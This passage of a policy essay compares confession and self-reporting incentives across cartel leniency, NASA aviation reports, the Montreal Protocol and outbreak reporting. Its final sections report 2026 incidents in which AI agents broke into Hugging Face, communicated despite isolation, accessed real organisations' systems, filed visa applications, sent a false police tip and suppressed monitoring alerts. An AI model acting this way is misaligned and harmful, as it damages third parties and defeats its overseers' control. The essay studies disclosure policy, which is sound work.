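When the French competition authority surveyed firms and lawyers in 2014, both groups named the administrative burden of applying as the main reason not to come forward. This is believable, because an applicant has to reconstruct years of secret meetings, find former employees and often repeat the exercise for several authorities. However, firms may have been reluctant to tell a regulator that they feared lawsuits. Lapenta concludes that no single cause accounts for the fall in applications, which seems right. None of the likely causes involves an authority withdrawing its promise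 of immunity.

### Should confessors escape damages too?

Britain has been considering whether to extend the pardon to private claims. The government had previously decided against it, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, but in October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the national regulator, asked ministers to reconsider. Under existing British law, courts cannot order confessors to disclose their leniency statements, and confessors generally owe damages only to their own customers and suppliers, unless other victims cannot get full compensation from the rest of the cartel. The CMA's *Opt-out collective actions regime review* submission proposed giving Type A applicants full immunity from damages. A court could withdraw this immunity if the other members could not pay, for example because they were all insolvent.

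The CMA argues that a victim's right to compensation is worth little if nobody discovers the cartel. Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026) describes a very similar proposal, which the government put out to public consultation in July 2026. The proposal responds to a fall in Type A applications, which Mayer Brown reports went from an average of 21 a year in 2014–16 to eight a year in 2022–24. Mayer Brown supports the change and wants it to cover directors and employees as well, but the firm is not neutral, because it defends companies against compensation claims.

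The fall from 21 to eight, about 62 per cent, coincided with a large increase in group claims on behalf of consumers in Britain. But applications fell by a similar proportion in many other countries between 2015 and 2021, including some where the law on damages had not changed. The British figures would be stronger evidence if Type B applications had stayed steady over the same years, as the arithmetic above predicts.

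The European Commission disagrees with the British approach. In early 2026 its cartel chief, Maria Jaspers, said that full immunity would deprive victims of compensation and could weaken the Commission's own cases, according to Jones Day's *No Blankets Allowed* (2026). The Commission often needs evidence from several members to prove a cartel, and Jaspers fears that a bigger reward for the first would discourage the second and third from coming forward. She also said that applicants from Asia had returned after several years' absence, without any such immunity. Their return is a good reason to doubt that damages are an insurmountable obstacle, but it doesn't show how many firms would come forward if they no longer faced damages.

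Both sides accept that someone should pay the victims. Under the British proposal, the members that did not confess first would pay the confessor's share, so even this very generous pardon widens the gap in penalties between the confessor and the rest. The proposal is therefore a stronger version of leniency and does not move towards removing penalties for everyone.

### Confessing to the smaller cartel

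Large companies sometimes collude in several products at once, so they can admit to one cartel to protect another. The Commission convicted the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel, for example, of taking part in nine cartels that ran between 1987 and 2007. According to FREE Policy Briefs, Akzo received seven leniency reductions, three of them full immunity, and only one increase in its fines for being a repeat offender. This does not show that Akzo used one confession to hide anything else, but its involvement in several cartels gave it more opportunity to do so.

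The United States has two policies aimed at such firms. Amnesty Plus, introduced in 1999, allows a firm that missed out on leniency for one product to get a lower fine by reporting a cartel in another. Penalty Plus exposes a firm to a heavier penalty if it fails to mention other cartels that the department later uncovers. Prosecutors ask every firm they charge whether it is colluding anywhere else, and employees who lie may face charges themselves.

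Marx and colleagues found that this question can backfire. In their model, Penalty Plus can increase confessions about the first product investigated but make convictions for other products less likely. A firm that has denied colluding on other products may lose the option of leniency for them, so its partners in a second cartel have less reason to fear that it will confess. Firms might then profit from forming what Marx and colleagues call a sacrificial cartel in a small market, where the fines would be low, and confessing to it to protect a cartel in a larger one.

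The sacrificial cartel is a theoretical possibility, and Marx and colleagues do not document a firm creating one. It is more likely that a firm that already has several secrets would confess the one it loses least by revealing, since this takes much less planning. Zhou's European results suggest otherwise, because an investigation in one market led to confessions in others. But the Commission had no equivalent of Penalty Plus, and Zhou could observe only the cartels that eventually came to light.

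The remedy in the model is to investigate a confessor's other products more often, which Marx and colleagues call cartel profiling. This makes a partial confession less useful for protecting a firm's other cartels, but it also makes the first confession less attractive, because admitting one cartel now prompts investigation of the rest of the business. An authority could reduce this deterrent by letting a firm confess to everything at once and giving it immunity for each cartel it is the first to report. A treaty body would face the same trade-off with a government that admitted to one undeclared site while operating another. If it relaxed its inspections in response to the admission, it would reward the government for disclosing only part of what it was hiding.

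### What is missing between states

Cartel leniency programmes support only one of the three treaty designs, the one that penalises governments that hide a breach but not those that admit it. The climate treaties have used the other two designs, which penalise every government in breach or none, but not this one.

It is much less certain that governments would respond to leniency as firms do, mainly because a government that secretly breaks a treaty usually acts alone. A cartel has at least two members, each holding evidence that could convict the others, whereas a lone government has no partner who might report the breach first. In the laboratory experiment, distrust between partners deterred cartels even when the authority had no chance of detecting them. A lone government with no chance of being detected would have nothing to fear. The pressure on it must come entirely from outside detection,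 which most authorities found the hardest part of the cartel system to keep up.

Some violations do involve other parties who might report them. Two governments might run a forbidden programme together, or one might buy equipment from a foreign supplier that wants a pardon. Some officials and contractors will also know about the violation. But a manager who reports a cartel can get immunity from the authority that would otherwise prosecute, whereas a treaty body cannot protect an official from prosecution at home for revealing state secrets.

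Competition authorities also have powers that treaty bodies lack. They can search offices without warning, demand documents and fine a firm whether or not it agrees. In some countries they can have its managers sent to prison, which gives the people who decide whether to confess a personal reason to do so. A treaty body depends on its members to impose any penalty, and a powerful state could refuse to pay. Governments have little reason to confess in exchange for leniency if they do not expect to be penalised.

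A government may also lose more by confessing than a firm does. A firm that reports a cartel loses future overcharges but keeps its factories and customers, whereas a government that reveals a secret weapons programme may have to give up the programme. Many of the firms in Gärtner and Zhou's study confessed only after their cartel had collapsed, when the secret had little value left. Governments may likewise find it easiest to confess to programmes they have already given up, which would be of little help if the treaty is meant to stop programmes that are still running.

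## Which non-punitive systems have drawn out honest reports?

Aviation safety reporting and the Montreal Protocol have both drawn out honest reports with gentler methods than cartel leniency, though neither was as free of penalties as its reputation suggests. American pilots and other aviation workers file thousands of reports a month about safety problems, including their own mistakes. In 1995, Russia told the other members of the Montreal Protocol that it would miss its deadline for phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals.

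### How pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

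The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded in 1975 with a programme that let anyone report a hazard or an error. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised people would be reluctant to trust the programme, because the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It therefore asked the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's system opened in April 1976.

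The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date and return it without keeping a copy. They also remove anything else that could identify the people involved and destroy the original report, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the pilot gets in return. The FAA will not ask NASA for the report or use it to punish anyone. It may still learn of the violation in another way, for example from a controller who saw the aircraft at the wrong altitude. In that case it can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if four conditions hold:

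- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove, using the stamped strip, that the report went in within 10 days.

NASA does not remove names from reports of crimes or accidents. It sends crime reports to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accident reports to the FAA and the official accident investigators. A pilot who reports deliberately breaking a rule without committing a crime stays anonymous, but can still face a penalty if the FAA learns of the violation some other way.

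The system is closer to a leniency programme than to a treaty that punishes nobody, because pilots who do not report face the full penalty if the FAA catches them. Reporting is safer than applying for cartel leniency, because the FAA never sees the report and so cannot learn of the violation from it. Reporting is also free and takes about half an hour, so even a pilot who sees only a 1 per cent chance of discovery does better to file.

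### What the aviation reports have achieved

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in the early days, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. It has received over 2.3 million in total. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent just over half of the February reports, private and other general aviation pilots 16 per cent, flight attendants 15 per cent and air traffic controllers 3 per cent.

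These totals overstate how many people choose to report to NASA directly. In its 2025 *Supporting Statement*, filed to renew the system's paperwork approval, NASA expected about 126,000 aviation reports a year. Airlines would forward 107,100 of them from their own reporting schemes, and only about 18,900 would come directly to NASA. Many reporters also admit no mistake of their own and instead describe problems such as a badly marked taxiway or a confusing chart.

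It is hard to say how many reports depend on the promise of immunity, because I know of no experiment that removed the protection and counted the reports. NASA predicts a "significant loss of safety data" without immunity, which is plausible because pilots need their licences to earn a living. But pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report a hazard, since they may be on the next plane to encounter it.

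The best evidence that the reports are useful comes from the specific changes they led to. NASA cannot fix hazards itself, so it sends alerts to those who can. It sent about 1,550 between 2014 and 2023, or one for every 600 reports. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport promised to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern. Reports also contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which keeps crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical parts of a flight.

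NASA itself describes the number of accidents prevented as "unknowable". Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision-warning equipment have improved too. The number of reports doesn't measure safety either, because it also depends on how much people fly. It fell by 39 per cent in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

Aviation is therefore better evidence for the fourth premise, that honest reports let others correct a problem, than for the claim that removing penalties produces the reports. A treaty would also struggle to copy aviation's anonymous reporting. NASA can warn every airport about a type of mistake without naming the pilot who made it, but a treaty body cannot help a country meet its target without knowing which country is in trouble. Anonymous reports could still help governments learn from one another's mistakes.

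### Admitting failure under the Montreal Protocol

UNEP's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998) describes three ways to raise a possible failure under the protocol. Another government can complain, the secretariat can ask questions, or a government can report itself. Under paragraph 4, a government that cannot fully comply "despite having made its best, bona fide efforts" may write to the secretariat and explain why.

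A committee of ten governments then examines the case and looks for an "amicable solution". It can visit the country to gather information only if the government invites it. The committee makes recommendations, and the full meeting of the parties decides what to do. The parties have agreed on a list of possible responses: assistance, cautions, and suspension of treaty rights, including trading rights. Governments that report themselves have no guarantee of immunity under the procedure.

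In its early years the committee dealt mostly with missing data. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol’s Non-Compliance Procedure*, found that direct questioning helped. In 1993 the committee invited nine governments to explain why they had not reported their baseline figures, the starting point for measuring later cuts. Six came, and five governments either brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting. But money had more influence in difficult cases. The parties got results almost immediately when they threatened to cut off Mauritania's funding. Victor concludes that a "hard" edge made the committee's soft approach more effective.

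### Russia and its neighbours

Russia inherited most of the Soviet Union's CFC factories and its obligations under the Montreal Protocol. It had to stop making and using CFCs and several related chemicals by 1 January 1996, apart from limited exemptions. Werksman (1996), in *Compliance and Transition*, notes that Russia had met its earlier targets because its economy had collapsed, as Russia itself admitted. The factories had not switched to other chemicals. To meet the 1996 deadline, Russia would have to cut industrial output or import expensive substitutes.

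Russia first warned the other parties in October 1994. In May 1995 it joined Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine in a statement that they might not be able to comply. Russia asked for up to five more years, financial help and no new restrictions on its exports. The five governments had intended to take their request for more time straight to the full meeting of the parties, but the committee instead treated the statement as a self-report of expected failure under paragraph 4.

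Victor says that none of the five acted entirely voluntarily. They were too industrialised to qualify for the protocol's own fund, which serves developing countries, so they needed money from the Global Environment Facility (GEF), a separate international fund. Before approving more projects in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, the GEF wanted the committee and the parties to endorse those countries' plans for returning to compliance, so a government that avoided the committee risked losing the money.

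The committee split the joint statement into separate cases. It left Poland and Bulgaria for later review because they had a chance of complying in 1996. Belarus and Ukraine produced none of the chemicals and agreed to stop exporting them. Russia was harder to deal with because it supplied the whole region and hoped to earn foreign currency from further sales.

In December 1995 the parties offered Russia help but also restricted its trade. UNEP's *Decision VII/18* recommended international assistance, with payment depending on Russia resolving with the committee any questions about its reports and actions. It allowed exports to other industrialised parties in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, if nobody resold the chemicals elsewhere. This implied that Russia could not sell to industrialised countries outside the group. The text was unclear about sales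 to developing countries, some of which competed with Russia in that market and had pushed for a ban.

Russia objected that the parties should have tried assistance and cautions before restricting trade, and it demanded a vote. The meeting adopted the decision "by consensus" anyway, over Russia's dissent. Russia had warned the parties about a future breach, and they restricted its trade before the deadline had passed. That could easily have discouraged other governments from reporting themselves. But Werksman expected the money to be worth more to Russia than the loosely worded restrictions would cost it.

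#### The money and the threat

The GEF approved a grant of up to $60 million in 1996, to be paid in three stages. The money helped companies that used the chemicals, such as makers of aerosols and refrigerators, switch to alternatives. By the time the project ended in 2004, Russia had received about $52 million, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004).

The World Bank realised early on that companies would be slow to switch while Russian factories were still selling cheap CFCs, so it organised a second scheme to pay seven producers to close their plants. The World Bank's *Project Progress Report and Third Tranche Submission* (1999) describes $19 million from donors and another $8.5 million to come from the GEF grant. The producers would get 30 per cent of their compensation once all of them had signed agreements, and the rest only after independent checks confirmed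 that every plant had closed permanently. The head of the UN Environment Programme said in edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* that the closures would remove half the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals used to fight fires.

In 1998, UNEP's *Decision X/26* said that Russia should be treated like a party in good standing, and continue to receive aid, as long as it was working towards its commitments and meeting them. If it failed, the parties would consider further trade measures to cut off the supply of CFCs and halons.

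Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. According to World Bank figures, its production of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage each does to the ozone layer, rose from about 14,200 tonnes in 1998 to 18,800 in 1999 and 29,000 in 2000. The producers may have been building up stocks to sell after the ban. Russia had promised to end production by 1 June 2000, but UNEP's *Decision XIII/17* gives the closing date for CFC production as 20 December. The parties recorded the missed targets and recommended more assistance instead of new trade measures. A year later, UNEP's *Decision XIV/35* confirmed from Russia's 2001 data that the phase-out was complete.

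Russia finished almost exactly five years late, so in practice it got the extension the parties had refused to grant formally. The outcome was still good for the ozone layer. The conditions on payment look particularly well designed, because the producers could not collect most of their compensation by promising to close or by filing a favourable report.

It is less clear how much the aid sped up the phase-out. Russian use of the chemicals had been falling steeply before the first grant, as factories closed or cut production. The protocol's technical advisers acknowledged that doing nothing might end the use of CFCs sooner, by driving the companies that depended on them out of business. They rejected that option because it could have eliminated thousands of jobs. The World Bank rated the project's outcome satisfactory but the Russian government's performance unsatisfactory. The strongest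 argument for the aid is that it permanently closed plants that might otherwise have expanded again when the economy recovered.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010 the Montreal Protocol had banned almost all CFC production worldwide, and governments were reporting close to none. But in 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that atmospheric levels of CFC-11, once widely used to make insulating foam, were falling about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, and said the most likely cause was new, unreported production.

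Measurements from South Korea and Japan helped locate the source. When the wind blew from eastern China, the air contained more CFC-11 than expected. Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined these readings with weather models and concluded in 2019 that annual emissions from eastern China had grown by about 7,000 tonnes, mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That explained at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global increase. They could not trace the rest, partly because many regions are too far from a monitoring station.

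The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam companies directly. In 2018 it reported that eighteen companies in ten provinces had confirmed using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

Self-reporting missed this production because the Chinese government collected figures from registered companies, and illegal workshops did not register their output. Officials in Beijing may have believed their figure was correct, and there is no public evidence that they knew otherwise. In 1999, China had agreed to close its CFC producers in return for about $150 million from the protocol's fund. That money helped to close known factories, but it gave nobody a reason to reveal a new one. A workshop owner who came forward would have lost the business and faced prosecution.

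The parties responded without penalising China. In late 2018 they asked governments for information and asked their scientific advisers for further analysis. China inspected foam companies, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders. By 2019, emissions from eastern China had returned to roughly their earlier level, and global emissions had also fallen sharply. A cooperative response seems to have worked well once outsiders had found the problem. China could hardly ignore measurements that other countries could repeat, and it could act against private offenders without admitting that the state had cheated.

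### Why some reports came in and others did not

The pilots and the Russian government had mostly failed by accident or for lack of means. Reporting protected the pilots from suspension and brought Russia money. Both also had little to gain from silence, because a controller may already have seen a pilot's mistake, and Russia could hardly hide the region's main CFC industry from customers and competitors. The illegal Chinese producers, by contrast, were breaking the rules for profit, would have been punished for confessing and could keep earning money as long as they stayed hidden.

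The two successes share all of these features, so comparing them cannot establish which one matters most. Many governments that fall behind on their climate plans under the Paris Agreement also lack resources, but the agreement's compliance committee, which can neither punish nor fund them, mentioned no self-referrals in its July 2026 report. Assistance, which rewards governments for admitting failure, therefore probably explains more of Russia's openness than the procedure's mild tone does.

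Even Russia may not have been equally open about everything. Its 1995 admission concerned a deadline it was plainly going to miss, whereas its trade in the chemicals was harder to see and more profitable to hide. Werksman cites a report that illegal imports into the European Union from Russia and Estonia in 1994 equalled the amount the EU could legally manufacture that year. Private smugglers may have been responsible, so this does not prove that the government lied. But Victor wrote that many observers privately doubted Russia's figures and could not check them independently.

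## What happens when outsiders punish an honest report?

The parties to the Montreal Protocol decided both how much help Russia received and how far to restrict its trade. Many treaty bodies have much less control over what happens to a government that reports a problem. They can promise not to punish it, but they cannot stop other governments from closing their borders or a prosecutor from bringing a case. A third-party penalty is any harm that someone other than the body receiving the report imposes on the discloser. In the confession condition, it is part of c, the other costs of confessing.

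### The duty to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* explains that a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of finding a possible international health emergency on its territory. For most diseases, officials consider four questions: whether the impact is serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. They must notify the WHO if the answer to any two is yes. Likely travel restrictions therefore count towards the duty to report an outbreak, even though they may be the government's strongest reason to conceal it.

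The WHO cannot fine a government that reports late, but it can ask the government to confirm rumours from doctors, journalists or foreign laboratories, which makes silence riskier. It also has no penalty for other governments that overreact to a report. They may restrict travel more than the WHO advises if they have scientific grounds and explain their reasons.

The WHO advised against border restrictions when it declared the COVID-19 emergency in January 2020, but *The Unintended Consequences of Information Provision* (2022) describes entry bans, flight suspensions and border closures as commonplace during the pandemic. Governments do not necessarily mean these measures as punishment. *International border restrictions during COVID-19 as global health security theatre* notes that some governments told the WHO they were compensating for a weak capacity to handle outbreaks at home, while other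 research suggests that closing a border is politically useful whether or not it works.

### South Africa and Omicron

South Africa notified the WHO of a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, on 24 November 2021, and its scientists announced it publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would suspend flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. The United States barred most travellers from eight southern African countries from 29 November. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting variants.

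Dutch health officials then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had notified anyone. Neither Britain nor the United States added the Netherlands to its list. This suggests that the bans depended partly on who had reported first, not only on where the variant was. But the bans also covered neighbours such as Lesotho that had announced nothing. Some caution was also understandable, because nobody knew in late November how dangerous Omicron was. Britain lifted its restrictions in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, by which time the variant was spreading widely in both countries.

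The travel bans did not stop South African scientists from reporting two more Omicron lineages the following year. They would have struggled to hide the first one anyway, because laboratories in Botswana and Hong Kong had also found it. The bans are good evidence that outsiders penalise honest reports, but they don't show that governments report less as a result.

### Do expected restrictions delay reports?

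In *Concealing Disease*, Worsnop (2019) looked for this effect in data on how promptly governments reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014. A government may report late because it doesn't know about an outbreak, or because it knows and prefers to wait. Worsnop found evidence that unwillingness caused delays beyond those caused by inability, and concluded that better disease surveillance may not be enough unless reporting also does governments less harm.

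The two explanations are hard to separate because nobody can observe what a health minister feared. Countries with a lot of trade and tourism to lose also tend to have better laboratories, so they may report faster even if they are more tempted to wait.

*Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks*, a study of meningitis, comes closer to a before-and-after test. It followed reports to the WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After a 1987 outbreak associated with the pilgrimage to Mecca, pilgrims faced stricter vaccination requirements, and fewer countries reported cases. After a large epidemic in 1996, a new international scheme began supplying vaccine to countries that reported outbreaks, and reporting rose among countries that had not reported before. The epidemics themselves and better laboratories may explain some of this, but both changes are in the direction the confession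 condition predicts. The second change also resembles Russia's case, in which money made it worthwhile to come forward.

Suppose a country would lose 100 from restrictions if it reported an outbreak, and there is a 60 per cent chance that other governments will learn of the outbreak anyway. The country would lose 60 on average by staying silent, which is 40 less than by reporting. Medical help worth more than 40 would therefore make reporting the better choice, provided that the country gets the help only if it reports.

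Suspicion can have a similar effect. Laxminarayan and Malani (2006), in *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, modelled restrictions that other governments impose because they fear an unreported outbreak. These restrictions penalise silence too, which narrows the gap between the consequences of reporting an outbreak and hiding it, but they also fall on countries with nothing to report.

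Fear of foreign reactions is only one barrier to reporting outbreaks. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region*, a study of field epidemiologists, found political and bureaucratic obstacles and shortages of staff, time and diagnostic tests below the national level. A promise from the WHO is of little use when a national government has not heard about an outbreak from its own provinces.

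### What the new health agreements changed

While governments were negotiating reforms after the pandemic, Think Global Health objected that the proposals focused on technical capacity and did not address the political and economic barriers to reporting. The final texts did more to reward reporting than to limit the penalties for it.

The 2024 amendments to the regulations took effect in September 2025. They created a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency, arrangements to help poorer countries find funding, and the non-punitive committee that the Congressional Research Service describes. Governments can still restrict travel more than the WHO advises. The United States, which had imposed one of the Omicron bans, rejected the amendments.

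Governments adopted the separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its planned system for sharing dangerous viruses and bacteria, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of their pandemic vaccines, treatments and tests as they produced them, at least half of it free. The WHO would distribute these supplies according to risk and need, so a country that hid its outbreak might receive as much as one that quickly shared a sample. Governments left the details of the system to an annex, which they had to adopt before the agreement could open for signature. The agreement also states that it gives the WHO no power to make countries accept travellers.

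### How AI developers came to report on themselves

Companies that build advanced AI also made disclosures in 2026. Several involved AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, summarises what METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found when OpenAI let them investigate. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated between 7 and 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

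Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system. The company had also told the police but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified its own models as the source. OpenAI wrote that its security team had noticed the unusual activity internally, but Hugging Face had already begun to contain the damage by the time the two companies spoke.

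OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, a rival developer, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, which the company had missed in its first search. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

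A later batch of cases was milder but involved the government. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites or worked around restrictions on data. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) cited a State Department official who said that one model had filed 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed.

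| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | First public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July | July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| Three intrusions (Anthropic) | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Fourth intrusion (Anthropic) | January | August | 9 September |
| Visa applications and other actions (Anthropic) | Visa forms in May and August | Late September | 9 October |

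Most of the delay came before Anthropic knew anything was wrong. It published its first three cases six days after finding them, but the January intrusion went unnoticed for months. Anthropic had the records all along, but nobody had checked them for incidents like this. This counts against the first premise, that those responsible know about their failures before anyone else does.

OpenAI's admission is weak evidence that developers will confess voluntarily. Hugging Face had already published its account and gone to the police, so OpenAI had to expect that someone would trace the attack. Anthropic's first disclosure is stronger evidence, because the two affected organisations it had reached had not noticed anything. But Anthropic looked for incidents only after a competitor had been embarrassed, much as an investigation in one market led European companies to confess to cartels in others.

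The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, also reported on itself. On 4 August it disclosed that Claude had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations during the institute's tests. This happened in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on and has since changed that practice.

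### Punished for the conduct or for the report?

The president's AI task force responded to Anthropic's October report by calling the incidents "fraudulent" use of government systems. It told all AI companies that reporting was "not optional" and that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement did not specify the penalties for failing to report. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that Philadelphia's police, who had received a false tip about a murder from one of Anthropic's models, called a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Much of this anger was about lateness. If officials penalize late or missing reports but not prompt ones, they will encourage prompt disclosure, but a company that comes forward and hears its conduct described as fraud may not notice that difference.

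Besides criticism, OpenAI faced legal action from California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who announced an investigation in September, served a subpoena on the 30th and sued on 16 November. Xinhua reports that the suit relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Bonta is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation proven against either of the two defendants.

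Most of the suit is about OpenAI's conduct. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Bonta could have made these claims even if OpenAI had said nothing and investigators had found the evidence themselves.

Other claims concern what OpenAI told the public. According to the complaint, the company acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If a court finds that OpenAI misled people by leaving out the rest, the penalty will be for concealment, and other companies will have a reason to publish more. But the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since OpenAI may still have been investigating some cases and companies have no settled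 definition of an incident. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of incidents.

OpenAI's openness also made the case easier to bring. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including an October report that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and that Bonta was singling it out for a challenge every major developer has identified.

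OpenAI's admission probably added little to its legal risk, because investigators might well have traced the Hugging Face attack anyway. Admitting an intrusion that the victim never noticed would add much more risk. The threat of lawsuits therefore most discourages reports of incidents that nobody could discover any other way, as the threat of damages claims does with cartels.

Disclosure has not visibly dropped so far. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced six further incidents and a new internal reporting process on 16 September. OpenAI continued to publish unflattering findings in October and November, after Bonta's subpoena. Anthropic, which could see what was happening to its rival, reported its own new cases in October. However, the lawsuit came after these disclosures, and a company that decides to look less carefully for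 incidents will not announce that decision.

### Legal duties to report AI incidents

California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act sets similar duties for the most capable general-purpose models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine their developers. Both laws penalise companies for failing to report and offer some confidentiality, but neither guarantees that a company won't be punished for what it reports.

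| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty for not reporting | $1 million per violation, for developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
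| Who can see the report | Exempt from public records requests, but the state can pass it to other agencies | Officials must protect confidential information |
| Immunity for what it reveals | None | None |

SB 53 defines "critical safety incidents" narrowly. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade controls counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so lawyers could argue over whether it qualified. The false visa applications almost certainly did not qualify. The EU's definition is broader in some ways, since it includes serious harm to property and violations of fundamental rights, but it also excludes minor incidents.

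SB 53's reporting deadline also starts running only when a company discovers an incident, so a developer that never reads its records may never have anything to report. Polinsky and Shavell describe the same problem with companies that avoid monitoring their employees. Anthropic's searches brought it bad publicity and a rebuke from the White House, while a company that did not search would have had neither. A law that requires developers to report incidents therefore also needs to require them to look for incidents.

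The EU's AI Act has the beginnings of a leniency rule. When national authorities fine companies under the Act, they must consider whether the company reported the violation itself. The separate provision on fining developers of general-purpose models does not include this requirement.

### What could protect an honest report?

Confidentiality works best when few people need the information and the authorities can reach them directly. A regulator could pass anonymous warnings to other AI developers, as NASA does in aviation. Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations in October, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Confidentiality works less well for an outbreak, because travellers and foreign hospitals need to know where it is.

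Secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge whether a company is being honest. Californians learned about the alleged gap between 80 incidents and 27 because the attorney general put it in a public complaint. SB 53 requires the state to publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027, which will show how many incidents developers report but not which developers have a poor record.

Legislators could instead keep the report out of court while leaving the underlying facts open. Under a similar American law for hospitals, lawyers generally cannot use what a hospital sends to a registered patient-safety organisation, but they can still use the patient's medical records. A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure (CIRCIA) goes further. It excludes a company's report from evidence and stops regulators from taking action based only on information in it. A company that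 fails to report can receive a subpoena, and prosecutors and regulators may use what it then hands over. This is close to the design that punishes only concealment. But CIRCIA mainly protects companies that hackers have attacked, and legislators may be less generous to a company whose own software carried out an attack.

A rule like this would have removed some of the extra risk in publishing more, but it would not have prevented a lawsuit against OpenAI, since Hugging Face had published its own account and Bonta could have demanded internal records. The rule would have to cover public reports as well as confidential filings, and companies might then publish damaging facts mainly to make them harder to use in court. Protecting the report but not the logs behind it would limit that danger.

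A fund could compensate a country that reports an outbreak for part of the trade and tourism it loses, with larger payments for faster reports. Such payments are less likely to reward bad behaviour than payments for reporting a treaty violation, because few governments would start an epidemic to collect the money, though some might spend less on prevention. The obstacle is that other governments would have to pay for losses caused by their own travel bans, and many refuse even to follow the WHO's advice on those bans.

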